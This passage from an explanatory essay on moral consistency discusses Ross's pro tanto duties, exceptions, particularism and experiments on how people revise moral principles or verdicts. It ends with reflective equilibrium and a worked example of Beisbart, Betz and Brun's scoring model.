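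The political theorist Joseph Femia argues more broadly, in *Elites, Participation, and the Democratic Creed* (1979), that the questionnaires in both studies were carelessly constructed and arbitrarily tied to a narrow, ahistorical conception of democracy. He also attacked the political use of their results, which seemed to show that educated and politically active people were the guardians of democracy and that much wider participation would be dangerous. His objection also bears on consistency, because a researcher who marks an answer as undemocratic has to decide what democracy requires, and a voter with another reasonable idea of democracy may not be contradicting herself.

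Qualifying a principle can make two views consistent without making either more defensible. A Tallahassee voter could say that by "people in the minority" she meant white people who had lost a vote. Her view about Black candidates would then fit her principle, but she would no longer hold the principle she seemed to share with nearly everyone else.

These answers also don't show what people would do. A few months before the survey, a Black candidate had campaigned for mayor of Tallahassee, and white residents did not try to obstruct him. Prothro and Grigg suggest that many people with undemocratic opinions are too apathetic to act on them, and that democracy may depend more on habits than on conscious agreement about principles.

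### Duties that can be outweighed

A person can also accept a principle without taking it to settle every case it covers. The philosopher W.D. Ross developed this idea in *What Makes Right Acts Right?* (1930), where he calls keeping a promise a *prima facie duty*. He means that the fact that an act keeps a promise always counts in its favour, though something else may count for more. He apologised for the term because it suggests a duty that only appears to exist at first sight. Many philosophers now call considerations of this kind *pro tanto* reasons.

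On this reading, Ana's principles give her a pro tanto duty not to confirm the job, because confirming it would be a lie, and a pro tanto duty to confirm it, because that would help her brother. We can write these as P(not C) and P(C). Neither implies what she ought to do overall, so the rule that no act is both required and forbidden doesn't apply to them. Overall, she ought to do whichever act has the greater balance of reasons in its favour.

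Ross gives her some help in weighing them. He thinks that anyone who enters a conversation implicitly promises not to lie, so a lie is a kind of broken promise. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010), he also holds that a lie normally injures the person who hears it. He thinks the duties to keep promises and not to injure people generally outweigh the duty to do good. But he also thinks personal relations, such as those between friends or between child and parent, create duties that we don't owe to strangers, and the weight of these duties depends on the circumstances. Ross would allow a lie to save a friend from a murderer, but a job is a much weaker reason to lie.

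None of this proves that Ana should refuse. Ross says no principle lets us deduce whether an act is right on the whole from the considerations for and against it. He compares judging an act to judging a poem, which may be beautiful in some respects and not in others. Ana can study the situation and form a considered opinion, but she can never be certain.

John Rawls complained that a theory which lists principles without a reasonable way to weigh them is only "half a conception". The encyclopedia's entry replies on Ross's behalf that Rawls gives his principle of basic rights absolute priority over his principle of fair distribution, so he would have to forbid even a trivial violation of someone's rights that brought a massive benefit to the worst off. A strict ranking gives clearer guidance, but it sometimes seems wrong.

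Ross's reading also makes it harder to show that someone is inconsistent. The voters who would let only taxpayers decide could say that equal influence matters but that something else outweighs it here. An interviewer could check this by asking whether excluding the other citizens is at all unfair to them. A voter who saw nothing unfair in it would not be treating equal influence as something that always counts.

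### Exceptions and their exceptions

If Ana wants a principle that settles cases, she can specify it by adding clauses of the kind discussed earlier, or she can write exceptions into it. She might adopt "tell the truth to anyone who is entitled to rely on your word". An employer who asks for a reference is entitled to rely on it, so she would have to refuse to lie for her brother. She might instead adopt "always tell the truth, except when a lie would spare a relative serious harm". She would then have to decide whether losing this job would seriously harm her brother, but she would no longer have to weigh truth against family.

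These principles work best in cases their author foresaw. Suppose losing the job would seriously harm him because he is about to lose his flat. Ana's exception now permits the lie. But if the job is driving a school bus and he has invented the experience that makes him seem safe, she will want an exception to her exception. If he will be fully retrained before he drives, she may want a further one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* notes that exceptions to principles are common and that exceptions to those exceptions are not unusual. Some philosophers conclude that principles of this kind will always have exceptions.

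Instead of listing exceptions, Ana could write "other things being equal, tell the truth". The principle would then cover unforeseen cases, but she would have to judge each time whether other things were equal, and much of the answer would depend on that judgment.

It also matters when she adds an exception. If she adds it before her brother calls, she can use it to decide whether to lie. If she adds an exception for brothers who need jobs after deciding to lie, her principles will be consistent again, but they played no part in her decision. People can make almost any verdict fit almost any principle by adding exceptions afterwards.

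### Reasons that change sides

Jonathan Dancy even doubts that lying always counts against an act. According to PhilPapers' *Moral Particularism*, he holds that moral thought doesn't depend on having suitable principles, a view called *particularism*. He supports it with *holism* about reasons, the claim that a reason for an act in one case may be no reason, or a reason against it, in another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) gives the example of a funny remark. Its humor may be a reason to make it at a party, a reason not to make it elsewhere, and no reason either way in a third situation.

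The same can happen with Ana's principles. In a card game that depends on bluffing, the fact that a statement is false need not count against making it. If a job applicant is her brother, that may be a reason to help him write his application, but if she sits on the hiring panel, it is a reason to leave the decision to others. Someone who follows Ross could reply that Ana still has a reason to favour her brother when she is on the panel, but that her duty to be fair outweighs it. The two sides would often agree about what Ana should do but disagree about whether she had any reason to choose the option she rejected.

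Holism is only the claim that any reason could count differently in another case, so some reasons may in fact count the same way every time. Some particularists deny that there are moral principles, while others think mainly that we shouldn't let them guide us.

For a particularist, Ana's principles can't clash with her verdict about her brother, because they never implied one. She may still use them as reminders that confirming the job would be a lie and that he needs help. But they don't determine whether either fact matters in this case, or whether it counts for or against confirming the job. She has to judge each case afresh, and other people will find it harder to predict what she will do. That matters to the employer, who asks for references because he expects most people to follow a rule about them.

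Particularists can still object to some inconsistencies. Philosophers on both sides generally accept that two situations can't differ morally unless they also differ in some other way. If Ana would lie for her brother but condemns a colleague for telling the same kind of lie for his sister, she has to point to a difference between the cases. Without appealing to any general principle about minorities, a critic could likewise ask the Tallahassee voters what difference between a Black candidate and a white one justified barring only the Black candidate.

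Ana's principles may also be only practical advice. The encyclopedia's entry on particularism distinguishes *standards*, which explain why acts are right or wrong, from *guides*, which help people decide. In the stock market, "buy low and sell high" is a standard because it explains what counts as success, but "have a diversified portfolio" is a more useful guide for an investor. Ana may say "one should always tell the truth" because people who make exceptions tend to make too many. If so, the conflict with "family comes first" shows that two good pieces of advice don't cover this case, but her view of what makes an act right may still be consistent.

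If she tells the employer the truth and her brother loses the job, we can learn something about which reading she holds by asking what she thinks she owes him. If she meant both principles as unqualified rules, she has broken one and wronged him. If she meant them as Ross would, she was right to refuse, but her brother's claim on her still counted, and she may think she should help him with his next application. If her principle was "family comes first, except when it would take a lie", it required nothing of her here. A particularist could think helping him deceive an employer was never a favour worth doing. Her answer is only partial evidence, since she may feel she owes him something simply because he is upset.

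## What people give up when a principle and a case conflict

Ana's principle about family and her verdict about the phone call may conflict. If they do, she can weaken the principle, change the verdict, or leave both as they are. Psychologists and economists have put people in similar positions and recorded what they gave up. The results vary between experiments, partly because most of them let people change only the principle or only the verdict.

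### One patient killed for five

Most people agree that in life-or-death situations one should "always take whatever means necessary to save the most lives". Almost everyone also thinks it wrong to kill one patient and use his organs to save five others. In *A Single Counterexample Leads to Moral Belief Revision*, Horne, Powell and Hummel (2015) tested whether judging the transplant case would lower people's agreement with the principle.

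They recruited 195 people online and had each person judge six short stories, three of which raised moral questions. About half of them read the transplant case as the last story, and the others never saw it. Everyone then marked how much they agreed with the principle on a slider, and the computer recorded its position as a number from 0 to 100. The slider showed no numbers, so people couldn't easily remember their answer and repeat it when they rated the principle again about six hours later.

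People who had judged the transplant case agreed with the principle less. The usual measure of such a gap is *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of answers within a group. It was 0.79 straight after the stories and 0.59 six hours later, which psychologists count as medium to large. Only 67 of the 195 people came back for the later session. Their earlier ratings were similar to those of the people who didn't return, so there is no sign that they were an unusual group, but we don't know how the others would have answered. With so few people, we also can't tell whether the drop in *d* means that the effect was fading.

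The effect should have gone by the evening if people had only been upset by the story or had briefly wanted to look consistent. In a second experiment, in which 117 people completed both sessions, Horne and colleagues asked some participants about the principle only in the later session. Among these participants, a randomly chosen person who had not read the transplant case had a 67% chance of rating the principle higher than someone who had, where 50% would mean no effect. The chance was about 80% among people who had also rated the principle earlier that day. So people seem to shift even if nobody asks them about the principle straight away. Being asked may strengthen the shift, but the groups were too small to tell.

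Participants couldn't reconsider their verdict on the surgeon after rating the principle, so the experiment could show them revising the principle but not the verdict. Because nobody rated the principle before reading the stories, we also can't tell whether most people changed their view of it a little or a few changed theirs a lot.

A lower rating also doesn't show that someone gave up a belief. She may have read "whatever means necessary" without thinking of killing an innocent person, and the transplant case may have shown her that the words covered it. Horne and colleagues concede that some participants could have read the principle this way, but they think people would plausibly have such acts in mind when a sentence mentions life or death. If Ana says "one should always tell the truth" and a friend then describes a murderer at the door, she may agree less with her sentence even though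 her view of honesty hasn't changed.

### Philosophers and the order of two cases

If verdicts can change principles, anything that changes a verdict, even something irrelevant, might change a principle too. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning*, tested this by changing the order in which professional philosophers and other people read moral cases. Testing philosophers matters because of the argument that untrained people's errors tell us little about trained people's judgments, which Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* calls the expertise defence.

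Two of the cases closely resemble those of Denise and Frank. In Switch, someone saves five people by diverting a runaway boxcar onto a side track, where it kills one person. In Push, someone saves the five by shoving a man into the boxcar's path. The usual justification for judging Push more harshly is the *doctrine of double effect*, the principle that Hauser and colleagues tested. Philosophers trace it to Thomas Aquinas, and Philippa Foot brought it into mainstream philosophy in 1967. In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's version, harming someone as a means is worse than harming someone as a side effect. Diverting the boxcar would save the five even if the side track were empty, so the death there is a side effect. Pushing the man saves them only because his body slows the boxcar, so harming him is the means.

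People who read Switch first tend to accept it and then condemn Push, while those who read Push first condemn it and then tend to judge Switch nearly as harshly. Among the philosophers, 73% gave the two cases the same rating if they read Push first, compared with 54% if they read Switch first.

Later in the questionnaire, the philosophers said whether using one person's death as a means of saving several is morally better than, worse than or the same as causing a death as a side effect. Answering "worse" counts as endorsing the doctrine. *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (Schwitzgebel, 2012) reports that 62% of those who had read Switch first endorsed it, compared with 46% of those who had read Push first. The philosophers had also read a pair of moral luck cases, in which two people behave identically but only one causes harm, as when one of two drunk drivers kills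 someone. When both pairs came in the order that encourages people to rate the two cases differently, 70% endorsed the doctrine, compared with 28% when both came in the opposite order. Among those with a doctorate who specialised or claimed competence in ethics, the figures were still 62% and 29%.

These gaps are lower limits on the share of philosophers whose answers depended on the order. Philosophers who would give the same answer after either order don't affect the gap, and those who would endorse the doctrine only after one order offset those who would endorse it only after the other. If the groups were otherwise alike, the order of the trolley cases therefore determined the answers of at least 16% of philosophers, and the order of both pairs determined the answers of at least 42%, give or take sampling error.

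Schwitzgebel concludes that many of the philosophers were *rationalising*. The order influenced their verdicts, and they then endorsed whichever principle justified those verdicts. He claims only that the principle didn't produce the verdict, and points out that it may still be true.

A larger study, *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2015), supports only half of this account. It compared 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. The order of the cases again changed verdicts, and the philosophers were about as susceptible as the others. But order no longer had a detectable effect on whether philosophers endorsed the doctrine: 59% did after reading Switch first and 62% after reading it second. This time, other dilemmas came between the trolley cases and the question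 about the doctrine, and half the participants were told to reflect. Only 66 philosophers both answered under conditions close to the original ones and were unfamiliar with the earlier research, which is too few to show whether the original gap between 62% and 46% is real.

The same study produced another sign of rationalising. Instead of Push, some participants read Drop, in which someone pulls a lever that drops the victim into the boxcar's path. The doctrine treats the two cases alike, since both use the victim as a means, but only Push involves physical contact. Among the non-philosophers, 60% of those who read Push endorsed the doctrine, compared with 50% of those who read Drop. Apparently the contact made the act seem worse, and some people then justified their reaction with a principle that doesn't mention contact. The philosophers' figures, 63% and 57%, differed in the same direction,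 but the difference could easily be due to chance.

Zachary Horne, who also worked on the transplant study, and Jonathan Livengood question what the order effects show, because someone who reads a second case may have learned something from the first. Schwitzgebel (2015) replies that experts were unlikely to learn much from such familiar cases. Learning is even less likely to explain the result about the doctrine, because everyone had read both cases by the time they were asked about it.

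Regina Rini wonders why the philosophers didn't just remember their views. If someone asked Peter Singer whether rich people should help distant strangers, he wouldn't have to work out an answer, because he has written about it for decades. Perhaps the philosophers affected by the order of the cases had never formed an opinion about trolleys. In the later study, however, the 40% who said they already had a stable opinion were as susceptible to order as the rest. Rini is not convinced by their reports, since few people like to call their professional opinions unstable. She would prefer to test philosophers who rely on these judgments in their work.

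Sam Rickless suggests a more charitable explanation in a comment on Schwitzgebel's post. Someone who reads Switch first may notice that the agent diverts an existing threat, while someone who reads it after Push may notice that the agent's action kills someone. Both features could matter morally, and the order of the cases would affect which one people notice, much as a survey question can bring some considerations to mind and not others.

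Real debates rarely present cases in such quick succession, but order could matter there as well. Moral philosophers widely accept turning a trolley onto a track that loops back towards the five, even though it stops before reaching them only because it hits someone else. Michael Otsuka suspects that this may be because Judith Jarvis Thomson introduced the case alongside the ordinary one, in which most people accept turning the trolley. When he taught a looping case after a case like Push, most of the students who gave an opinion rejected turning the trolley. But in a preliminary look at published papers, Schwitzgebel and Cushman found no strong link between the order in which authors present the cases and the views they defend.

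### Choosing a principle for the verdict it gives

The philosophers had nothing to gain from either verdict, but Ana may want to help her brother, or may be tired of helping him, and either feeling could make one of her principles seem more convincing. In *The motivated use of moral principles* (2009), Uhlmann, Pizarro and colleagues looked for this effect by changing a detail that should not have affected people's judgments.

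College students and other members of the public read a story about sacrificing one innocent man to save a greater number of people. The man had a stereotypically White American name in some versions and a stereotypically Black one in others. Political liberals were more likely to endorse *consequentialism*, the view that an act's results determine whether it is right, when the name suggested that the man was White. Relatively conservative participants did not show this difference.

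Another experiment gave people both versions in turn. The name again influenced liberals' first answers, but their second answers were consistent with their first. They seem to have treated the principle they had just used as a general one that also bound them in the next case. A person can therefore choose a principle for a bad reason and still apply it sincerely.

This is stronger evidence of rationalising than an order effect is, because it is hard to think of a relevant feature that the name might have helped people notice. A history of racial injustice would be a reason to protect particular victims, but it wouldn't explain why the number of lives should matter more in general.

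Principles may still influence verdicts in other circumstances. *Principled moral sentiment and the flexibility of moral judgment and decision making* reports that people's agreement with rules against causing harm affected their judgments of moral dilemmas. In two of its studies, people judged policies that deliberately harm a resource to prevent greater harm to it. When they judged such a policy on its own, their approval depended partly on the moral rules they endorsed. When they judged it alongside the option of letting the greater harm happen, their approval was affected by the total harm but not by whether the harm was done or allowed. Agreement with a rule and a verdict that fits it could both come from the same feeling, so the link doesn't prove that the rule caused the verdict. But it is evidence against the idea that people never consult their principles and only add them afterwards.

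### When people keep the rule

In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) let people revise both the general rule and the particular choice. The rules came from decision theory and the choices were between gambles, so no moral question was involved. In the main experiment, 110 participants, mostly students at Ohio State University, first looked at abstract rules, such as "if you choose A over B and B over C, you should choose A over C". For each rule, they decided whether to let it determine a choice between gambles or to choose for themselves. Either decision could affect how much money they received, so they had a reason to pick only rules they wanted to follow.

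In one study, about 85% of participants accepted each of six standard rules for making choices. Only about 10% accepted the opposite of each rule, such as "if you choose A over B and B over C, you should choose C over A". Participants then chose between gambles that the researchers had selected because they often lead people to break the rules. Those who had accepted a rule broke it about as often (30% of the time) as those who had not (24%).

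Here is one of the violations. A participant picks black from these three gambles:

- Black: a 20% chance of $10.
- Gray: a 40% chance of $6.
- White: a 20% chance of $7.

On another screen, she is offered only black and gray and picks gray. White is plainly worse than black, so it is odd that removing it makes her switch. Her choices break the rule that someone who picks an option from a larger set should also pick it from a smaller set that contains it. The researchers show her the rule next to her two choices and explain the conflict in neutral language. She can drop the rule, change her choices, do both or leave everything as it was.

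Overall, people changed their choices to fit the rule much more often than they dropped it. An online version with 500 participants tested only one of the standard rules, the independence rule about mixing two gambles with a third. The table shows what people did when their choices broke a rule they had accepted.

| Rule they had accepted | Changed the choices to fit | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict | Other |
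|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard rules, laboratory | 47% | 13% | 37% | 3% |
| Opposite rules, laboratory | 20% | 35% | 33% | 11% |
| Independence, online | 31% | 24% | 40% | 5% |
| Opposite of independence, online | 31% | 22% | 41% | 6% |

When their choices conflicted with a rule, people in the laboratory changed their choices to fit the standard rules but tended to give up the opposite rules, so they were not just obeying whatever rule was on the screen. Online, people treated independence and its opposite almost identically, so their revisions don't show that they thought independence was the better rule. Nielsen and Rehbeck suggest that inattention and poor understanding added noise to the online answers.

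Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the original data one rule at a time. They looked for evidence that people were more willing to change their choices to fit the standard rule than to fit its opposite, and found robust evidence for only two of the six rules. These were the rule about A, B and C and the rule that the gray gamble broke. A new experiment with 451 people confirmed the result for the gray gamble's rule, though the effects were smaller. Some of the other rules had little data to compare. For example, participants broke the opposite of one rule only seven times.

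The rules that failed this test mostly involve combinations of probabilities, and Bayle and colleagues think that people may not recognise violations of complicated rules even when someone points them out. For example, 90% of the laboratory participants accepted a rule against choosing a gamble that offers uniformly worse chances, but when they broke it, they left the conflict in place about half the time. Some may have cared about consistency but not seen what was wrong. Others may have been tired, since people seemed to leave more conflicts in place towards the end of the session.

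### Why different things give way

Much of the variation comes from what each experiment allowed people to revise and when it asked them.

| What the researchers varied | What gave way | How long they followed it |
|---|---|---|
| Whether people judged the transplant case | Agreement with "save the most lives" | About six hours |
| The order of Switch and Push | The verdict on Switch and, in 2012 only, philosophers' view of the doctrine | The same session |
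| The victim's name | Liberals' choice of principle | The same session |
| Whether the accepted rule was a standard one or its opposite | Mostly the choices for standard rules, more often the rule itself for opposites | The same session |

Six hours is long enough to rule out a passing mood, but it is much shorter than a week, after which over half of Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's participants had reversed at least one verdict. Schwitzgebel thinks that such opinions are unstable and that, if reading Push first changes a philosopher's mind, something else may change it back on another occasion.

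People also tend to give up whatever they hold less firmly. In the 2015 trolley study, reading Switch second instead of first made its average rating one point worse on a seven-point scale, from 3.2 to 4.2, while the average for Push moved by only 0.3. Almost everyone is sure about the surgeon, so the transplant case is well suited to making people revise a principle. People change their minds more easily about whether to take a 20% chance of $10 or a 40% chance of $6. One of Nielsen and Rehbeck's online participants wrote that they had the most trouble with the choices that broke the rule, and that they switched them all to follow it. When someone is this undecided, a rule can settle the choice without correcting a mistake.

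People may also want to stand by whichever they committed to first, the rule or the choice. Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants endorsed a rule before they saw the gambles. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) contrasts this procedure with one by Humphrey and Kruse, who confront people directly without first asking them to endorse an abstract rule. Humphrey and Kruse found that people kept violating independence even after reading arguments for it, as Slovic and Tversky had found in 1974. But independence is also among the rules for which Bayle and colleagues found no clear effect, so the difference in procedure may not be the whole explanation.

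The evidence here doesn't suggest that people who think harder trust their immediate reactions less or side with principles more often. Schwitzgebel and Cushman told half of their participants to consider arguments on both sides and other versions of each case, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. These participants took about twice as long as the others, but the order of the cases affected them just as much. If they had come to distrust their reaction against pushing or dropping a man, they should have judged both acts less harshly than the others did. Instead, they judged them slightly more harshly. They also gave the two cases they read the same rating less often (39% of the time, compared with 54% without the instructions).

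The online gambling experiment also included puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer, which test whether people check their first thought. People who scored below average changed their choices to fit the independence rule about twice as often as they dropped it (36% and 17%). Those who scored above average did the two about equally often (27% and 30%). So people who were better at resisting a tempting answer were no more inclined to side with the rule. We can't infer from these results what happens when someone thinks about a principle for months, as Ana might.

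### Telling learning from rationalising

Suppose Ana refuses to lie for her brother and afterwards says that family comes first, except when that means lying. She may have learned from the case, either by noticing an unstated limit that her principle always had or by finding a good reason to add one. Or she may be rationalising, if she refused because she was annoyed with him that week and then found a principle that made the refusal look better. She could give the same explanation equally sincerely in either case. Many people in the trolley study by Hauser and colleagues could not explain their verdicts, which is one reason not to rely on her explanation alone.

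The transplant study fits learning fairly well, because its participants read a case that counts against the principle as worded and still rated the principle lower hours later. The study of victims' names fits rationalising much better. The order effects are harder to classify, because the order could either distract philosophers or help them see something.

If people are learning from Switch and Push, those who have thought about both should come to hold similar principles whichever they read first. In the 2012 experiment, philosophers who had read both cases still judged the doctrine differently depending on which they had read first. In the 2015 experiment they did not, but they may have corrected for the order, or it may never have affected their view of the doctrine. A better experiment would ask each philosopher about the doctrine before they read the cases, straight afterwards and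 a month later.

Researchers can also tell people what influenced them. In another comment on Schwitzgebel's post, Aaron Maltais proposes explaining order effects to philosophers and letting them reconsider. Someone who had noticed a relevant feature could then point to that feature and stand by her principle, while someone who had been rationalising might withdraw hers. Schwitzgebel thinks this might reduce the effect, but might also make it worse by strengthening people's desire to be consistent. Even if their answers became stable, they could still be wrong.

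To find out whether the transplant case made people reject their principle or only interpret it differently, researchers could let them rewrite it. A participant might change it to "save the most lives by any means except killing someone who is not already in danger". The researchers could then test whether her new wording predicts her verdicts on new cases better than the original did. If she had only found words to fit one verdict, it should do little better. The test would have to include cases in which the principle leads to a verdict she doesn't want. Uhlmann's participants were consistent from one case to the next, but the second case was nearly identical and came moments later, so inconsistency would have been obvious.

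A similar request from her mother, with whom she is on good terms, could test Ana's exception. If Ana agrees to lie for her mother but can't name a relevant difference between the two requests, her annoyance with her brother probably explains her earlier refusal better than the exception does. If she refuses again despite wanting to say yes, that is some evidence that the exception now guides her, even if she first thought of it as an excuse. Her refusal wouldn't show that she is justified in holding it.

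## Reflective equilibrium as a test of considered convictions

Ana may follow her exception for years even if it rests on a judgment she made while annoyed with her brother. The philosopher John Rawls proposed setting such judgments aside, then adjusting principles and the remaining judgments to each other until they agree. He called the result *reflective equilibrium*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, the method is dominant in moral and political philosophy, and far more philosophers use it than explicitly endorse it. They are probably using it whenever they amend a principle to fit an example, or accept an awkward judgment because a convincing principle implies it.

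### Which judgments count

Rawls published a first set of conditions in *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951). He wanted the judgments of competent people, meaning people who are reasonably intelligent and well informed, open to reasons, and able to imagine what is at stake for others. Even their judgments counted only if they met seven conditions:

| Condition | Source of error |
|---|---|
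| The judge will not suffer for the verdict | Fear |
| The judge does not stand to gain from it | Self-interest |
| The case involves an actual conflict of interests | Unfamiliar problems that people have had no chance to think about |
| The judge has looked into the facts and heard all sides | Ignorance and one-sidedness |
| The judge feels certain | Guessing |
| Competent judges at other times and places agree | Personal or local quirks |
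| The judge did not consciously apply a principle | Circular support |

The last condition matters when someone uses verdicts to test a principle. If Ana condemns a lie only because her rule about truth forbids it, her verdict is no evidence for the rule. The condition about actual conflicts would exclude all the runaway-train cases, because they are hypothetical.

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls defined a considered judgment as one that a person makes when she has the ability, the opportunity and the desire to judge correctly. These conditions exclude, respectively, judgments based on ignorance, judgments she makes while frightened or upset, and judgments she makes because she stands to gain or lose. He also excluded hesitant judgments. He later added that considered judgments can have any level of generality, so "one should always tell the truth" can be one too.

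If Ana was angry when she refused her brother, she should judge his request again once she is calm. Her wish to say yes would be suspect if he owed her money and needed the job to repay it.

The requirement of confidence is controversial. Joseph Raz objected that a lack of confidence in a judgment is no reason to dismiss it before reflection begins. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone with far-right commitments who is also hesitantly drawn to equality and liberty. If he discards his hesitant judgments at the start, he loses the ones that might have changed his mind.

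The conditions also don't exclude verdicts that depend on the order in which cases are presented, since trained philosophers with nothing to gain gave such verdicts. Judgments about which features count for or against an act may be steadier than overall verdicts. Andow (2019) tested this idea in *Are intuitions about moral relevance susceptible to framing effects?* and found tentative support for it.

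### Adjusting principles and judgments

Suppose Ana is sure of four verdicts. It would be wrong to tell the employer that her brother worked in the accounts office. It was fine to tell her grandmother that she loved the scarf. It would be right to lie to a murderer who was looking for her brother. And it was kind to tell her mother, who was anxious about a medical test, that the result was normal when it wasn't.

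Ana looks for a principle that explains these verdicts and tries "never mislead people about something they need to know for a decision". The employer is deciding whom to hire, so the principle forbids the false reference. Her grandmother had nothing to decide, so it allows the remark about the scarf. But the murderer is deciding where to look, so the principle forbids lying to him too. Ana is surer of her verdict than of the principle, so she adds "unless they would use it to harm someone".

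What Ana told her mother, who had to decide about treatment, is still wrong under the amended principle. This time Ana finds the principle more convincing than her verdict, so she now judges that she was wrong to hide the result.

Ana then applies the principle to a question she hasn't settled, whether the hospital may conceal a harmless mistake from a patient. The principle seems to allow it if the patient has no decision to make. Ana is uneasy because a patient might want to choose another hospital, so she has to consider whether that counts as a decision. She keeps revising her principles and judgments until they agree.

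No rule determines whether Ana should revise the principle or the verdict. Rawls called even firm convictions only "provisional fixed points". Each time, she has to decide which she finds harder to give up. But she can't add exceptions as freely as someone defending a single verdict, because each exception also has to fit her other judgments.

### Narrow and wide equilibrium

If Ana stops once she has principles that match her initial judgments, with only small corrections, she has reached a *narrow* reflective equilibrium. This gives her an orderly description of her outlook but little reason to think it is a good one.

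Rawls preferred a *wide* equilibrium, which Norman Daniels analysed in *Wide Reflective Equilibrium and Theory Acceptance in Ethics* (1979). On Daniels's account, a person has to make her considered judgments fit with her moral principles and her background theories, for instance about what a person is or how societies work. Ana would have to consider rival principles, such as the principle that we owe our relatives no more than we owe our friends, and the arguments for and against each. She might also use a method for choosing principles, such as imagining what an ideally informed adviser would approve, but she would keep it only if, on reflection, it fitted her judgments.

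Daniels added an *independence constraint* to exclude principles that fit a person's judgments only by accident. Suppose Ana supports "family comes first" with a theory that people can flourish only in close families. If she believes the theory only because she already thinks family comes first, it adds no support. The theory has to rest at least partly on something else, such as evidence about how people's lives go. Michael DePaul replied that Ana could also catch accidental fits by considering enough cases.

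Wide reflection can change people's convictions a great deal. DePaul describes people who undergo a moral conversion, for example after reading Marx or Nietzsche, and reject much of what they used to believe. Catherine Elgin gives initial convictions more protection. She holds that people should not give them up without a reason, though new considerations can sometimes displace them.

This disagreement affects what we can call Ana's considered values. A narrow equilibrium stays close to what she says now, but she may hold parts of it only because she has never heard a good objection. She will have tested a wide equilibrium more thoroughly, but it may contain values she would reject today. She also can't fully reach a wide equilibrium, because ideally she would consider every plausible principle and relevant argument. Rawls doubted that anyone could do this, and compared his own theory with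 only a few familiar alternatives.

### Scoring a set of convictions

Words such as "fit" and "agree" leave much of the method vague. In *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021) built a computer model of the method. The model starts with a fixed pool of sentences about a topic and the logical relations between them. A person's *commitments* are the sentences she accepts. She can't accept both a sentence and its negation, but her commitments may conflict in less obvious ways. A *theory* is a consistent set of sentences from the pool, called its principles. The theory's *content* is everything that follows from its principles.

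An *achievement function* scores each combination of commitments C and theory T, given the person's initial commitments C₀:

Z(C, T | C₀) = α_A · A(C, T) + α_S · S(T) + α_F · F(C | C₀)

The three weights α_A, α_S and α_F are non-negative and add up to 1. In the definitions below, N is the number of sentences in the pool, counting a sentence and its negation as one.

- *Account*, A = 1 − (D/N)², measures how well the theory fits the commitments. D rises by 1 for each commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply, and by 0.3 for each implication of the theory on which the person takes no view.
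- *Systematicity*, S = 1 − ((p − 1)/c)², measures how much the theory covers with how few principles. Here p is the number of principles and c is the number of sentences in the content. A theory without principles scores 0.
- *Faithfulness*, F = 1 − (L/N)², measures how much of the starting point survives. L is the number of initial commitments that the person has dropped or now denies. She can add new commitments without lowering the score.

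A combination with the highest possible Z is a *global optimum*. Beisbart and colleagues call it a reflective equilibrium only if its theory and commitments are also consistent with each other. In a *full* equilibrium, the commitments are exactly the content of the theory.

We can apply the model to Ana with a pool of five sentences:

- Truth: "It is always wrong to lie."
- Family: "Family comes first, even when that takes a lie."
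- Limited family: "Family comes first, except when that takes a lie."
- Refusal: "I should refuse to confirm my brother's job."
- Help: "I should help him with his next application."

She initially accepts four claims, called truth, family, refusal and help. Truth implies refusal. Family implies help but also that refusal is false, so she can't consistently hold both truth and family. Another claim, limited family, implies help and that family is false.

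Consider three positions she could reach:

1. **Strict truth.** Truth is her only principle. She accepts refusal, rejects family and no longer has a view about help.
2. **Truth with limited family.** These are her two principles. She accepts refusal and help, and rejects family.
3. **Unresolved conflict.** She has the same two principles and accepts refusal and help, but she still accepts family too.

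Under strict truth, she gives up two initial commitments, family and help, so the position's faithfulness is 1 − (2/5)² = 0.84. In the position with limited family, she gives up only one, so its faithfulness is 0.96. That position needs two principles to cover five sentences, so its systematicity is 1 − (1/5)² = 0.96. In the unresolved position, she keeps all her commitments, but one contradicts her theory, which reduces account to 0.96.

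The last three columns show Z when faithfulness has a weight of 0.1, 0.3 or 0.6 and the other two measures share the rest equally:

| Position | A | S | F | Z at α_F = 0.1 | Z at α_F = 0.3 | Z at α_F = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict truth | 1 | 1 | 0.84 | **0.984** | 0.952 | 0.904 |
| Truth with limited family | 1 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.978 | **0.974** | 0.968 |
| Unresolved conflict | 0.96 | 0.96 | 1 | 0.964 | 0.972 | **0.984** |

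Each position scores highest at one of the weights. Of the three, strict truth scores highest when the weight on faithfulness is below 1/7, and the unresolved position scores highest when it is above 1/3. At a weight of 0.6, no other combination of theory and commitments scores higher than the unresolved position. But that position isn't an equilibrium, because Ana's belief in family contradicts her theory, so she has no reflective equilibrium at that weight.

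Beisbart and colleagues discuss three views about how the weights should be set. The method might require particular weights, the weights might depend on the topic and context, or each person might choose her own. If Ana chooses, she can get any of the three results by deciding how much to protect what she already believes. Whether reflective equilibrium is too conservative, as Brandt and others have complained, depends in the model on the weight of faithfulness.

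### How a conviction can disappear

The model also includes a procedure for reaching an equilibrium. The computer holds the commitments fixed and finds the theory that gives the highest Z, then holds that theory fixed and finds the best commitments. It repeats these two steps until neither the theory nor the commitments change, which Beisbart and colleagues prove must eventually happen. They call the result a *fixed point*.

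If we follow this procedure for Ana with a weight of 0.1 on faithfulness, her convictions change as follows:

1. The best theory for her initial commitments has two principles, truth and help. Help serves as a principle of its own.
2. Given this theory, she rejects family.
3. Truth alone now makes a better theory, because the gain in systematicity outweighs the loss in account.
4. Her theory no longer supports help, so she drops that commitment as well.

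She ends up with the principle of strict truth. She had a reason to reject the family principle, since it conflicted with her belief that lying is always wrong. But nothing she believed counted against helping her brother with his next application. She lost her conviction about helping him because no other principle in her theory supported it.

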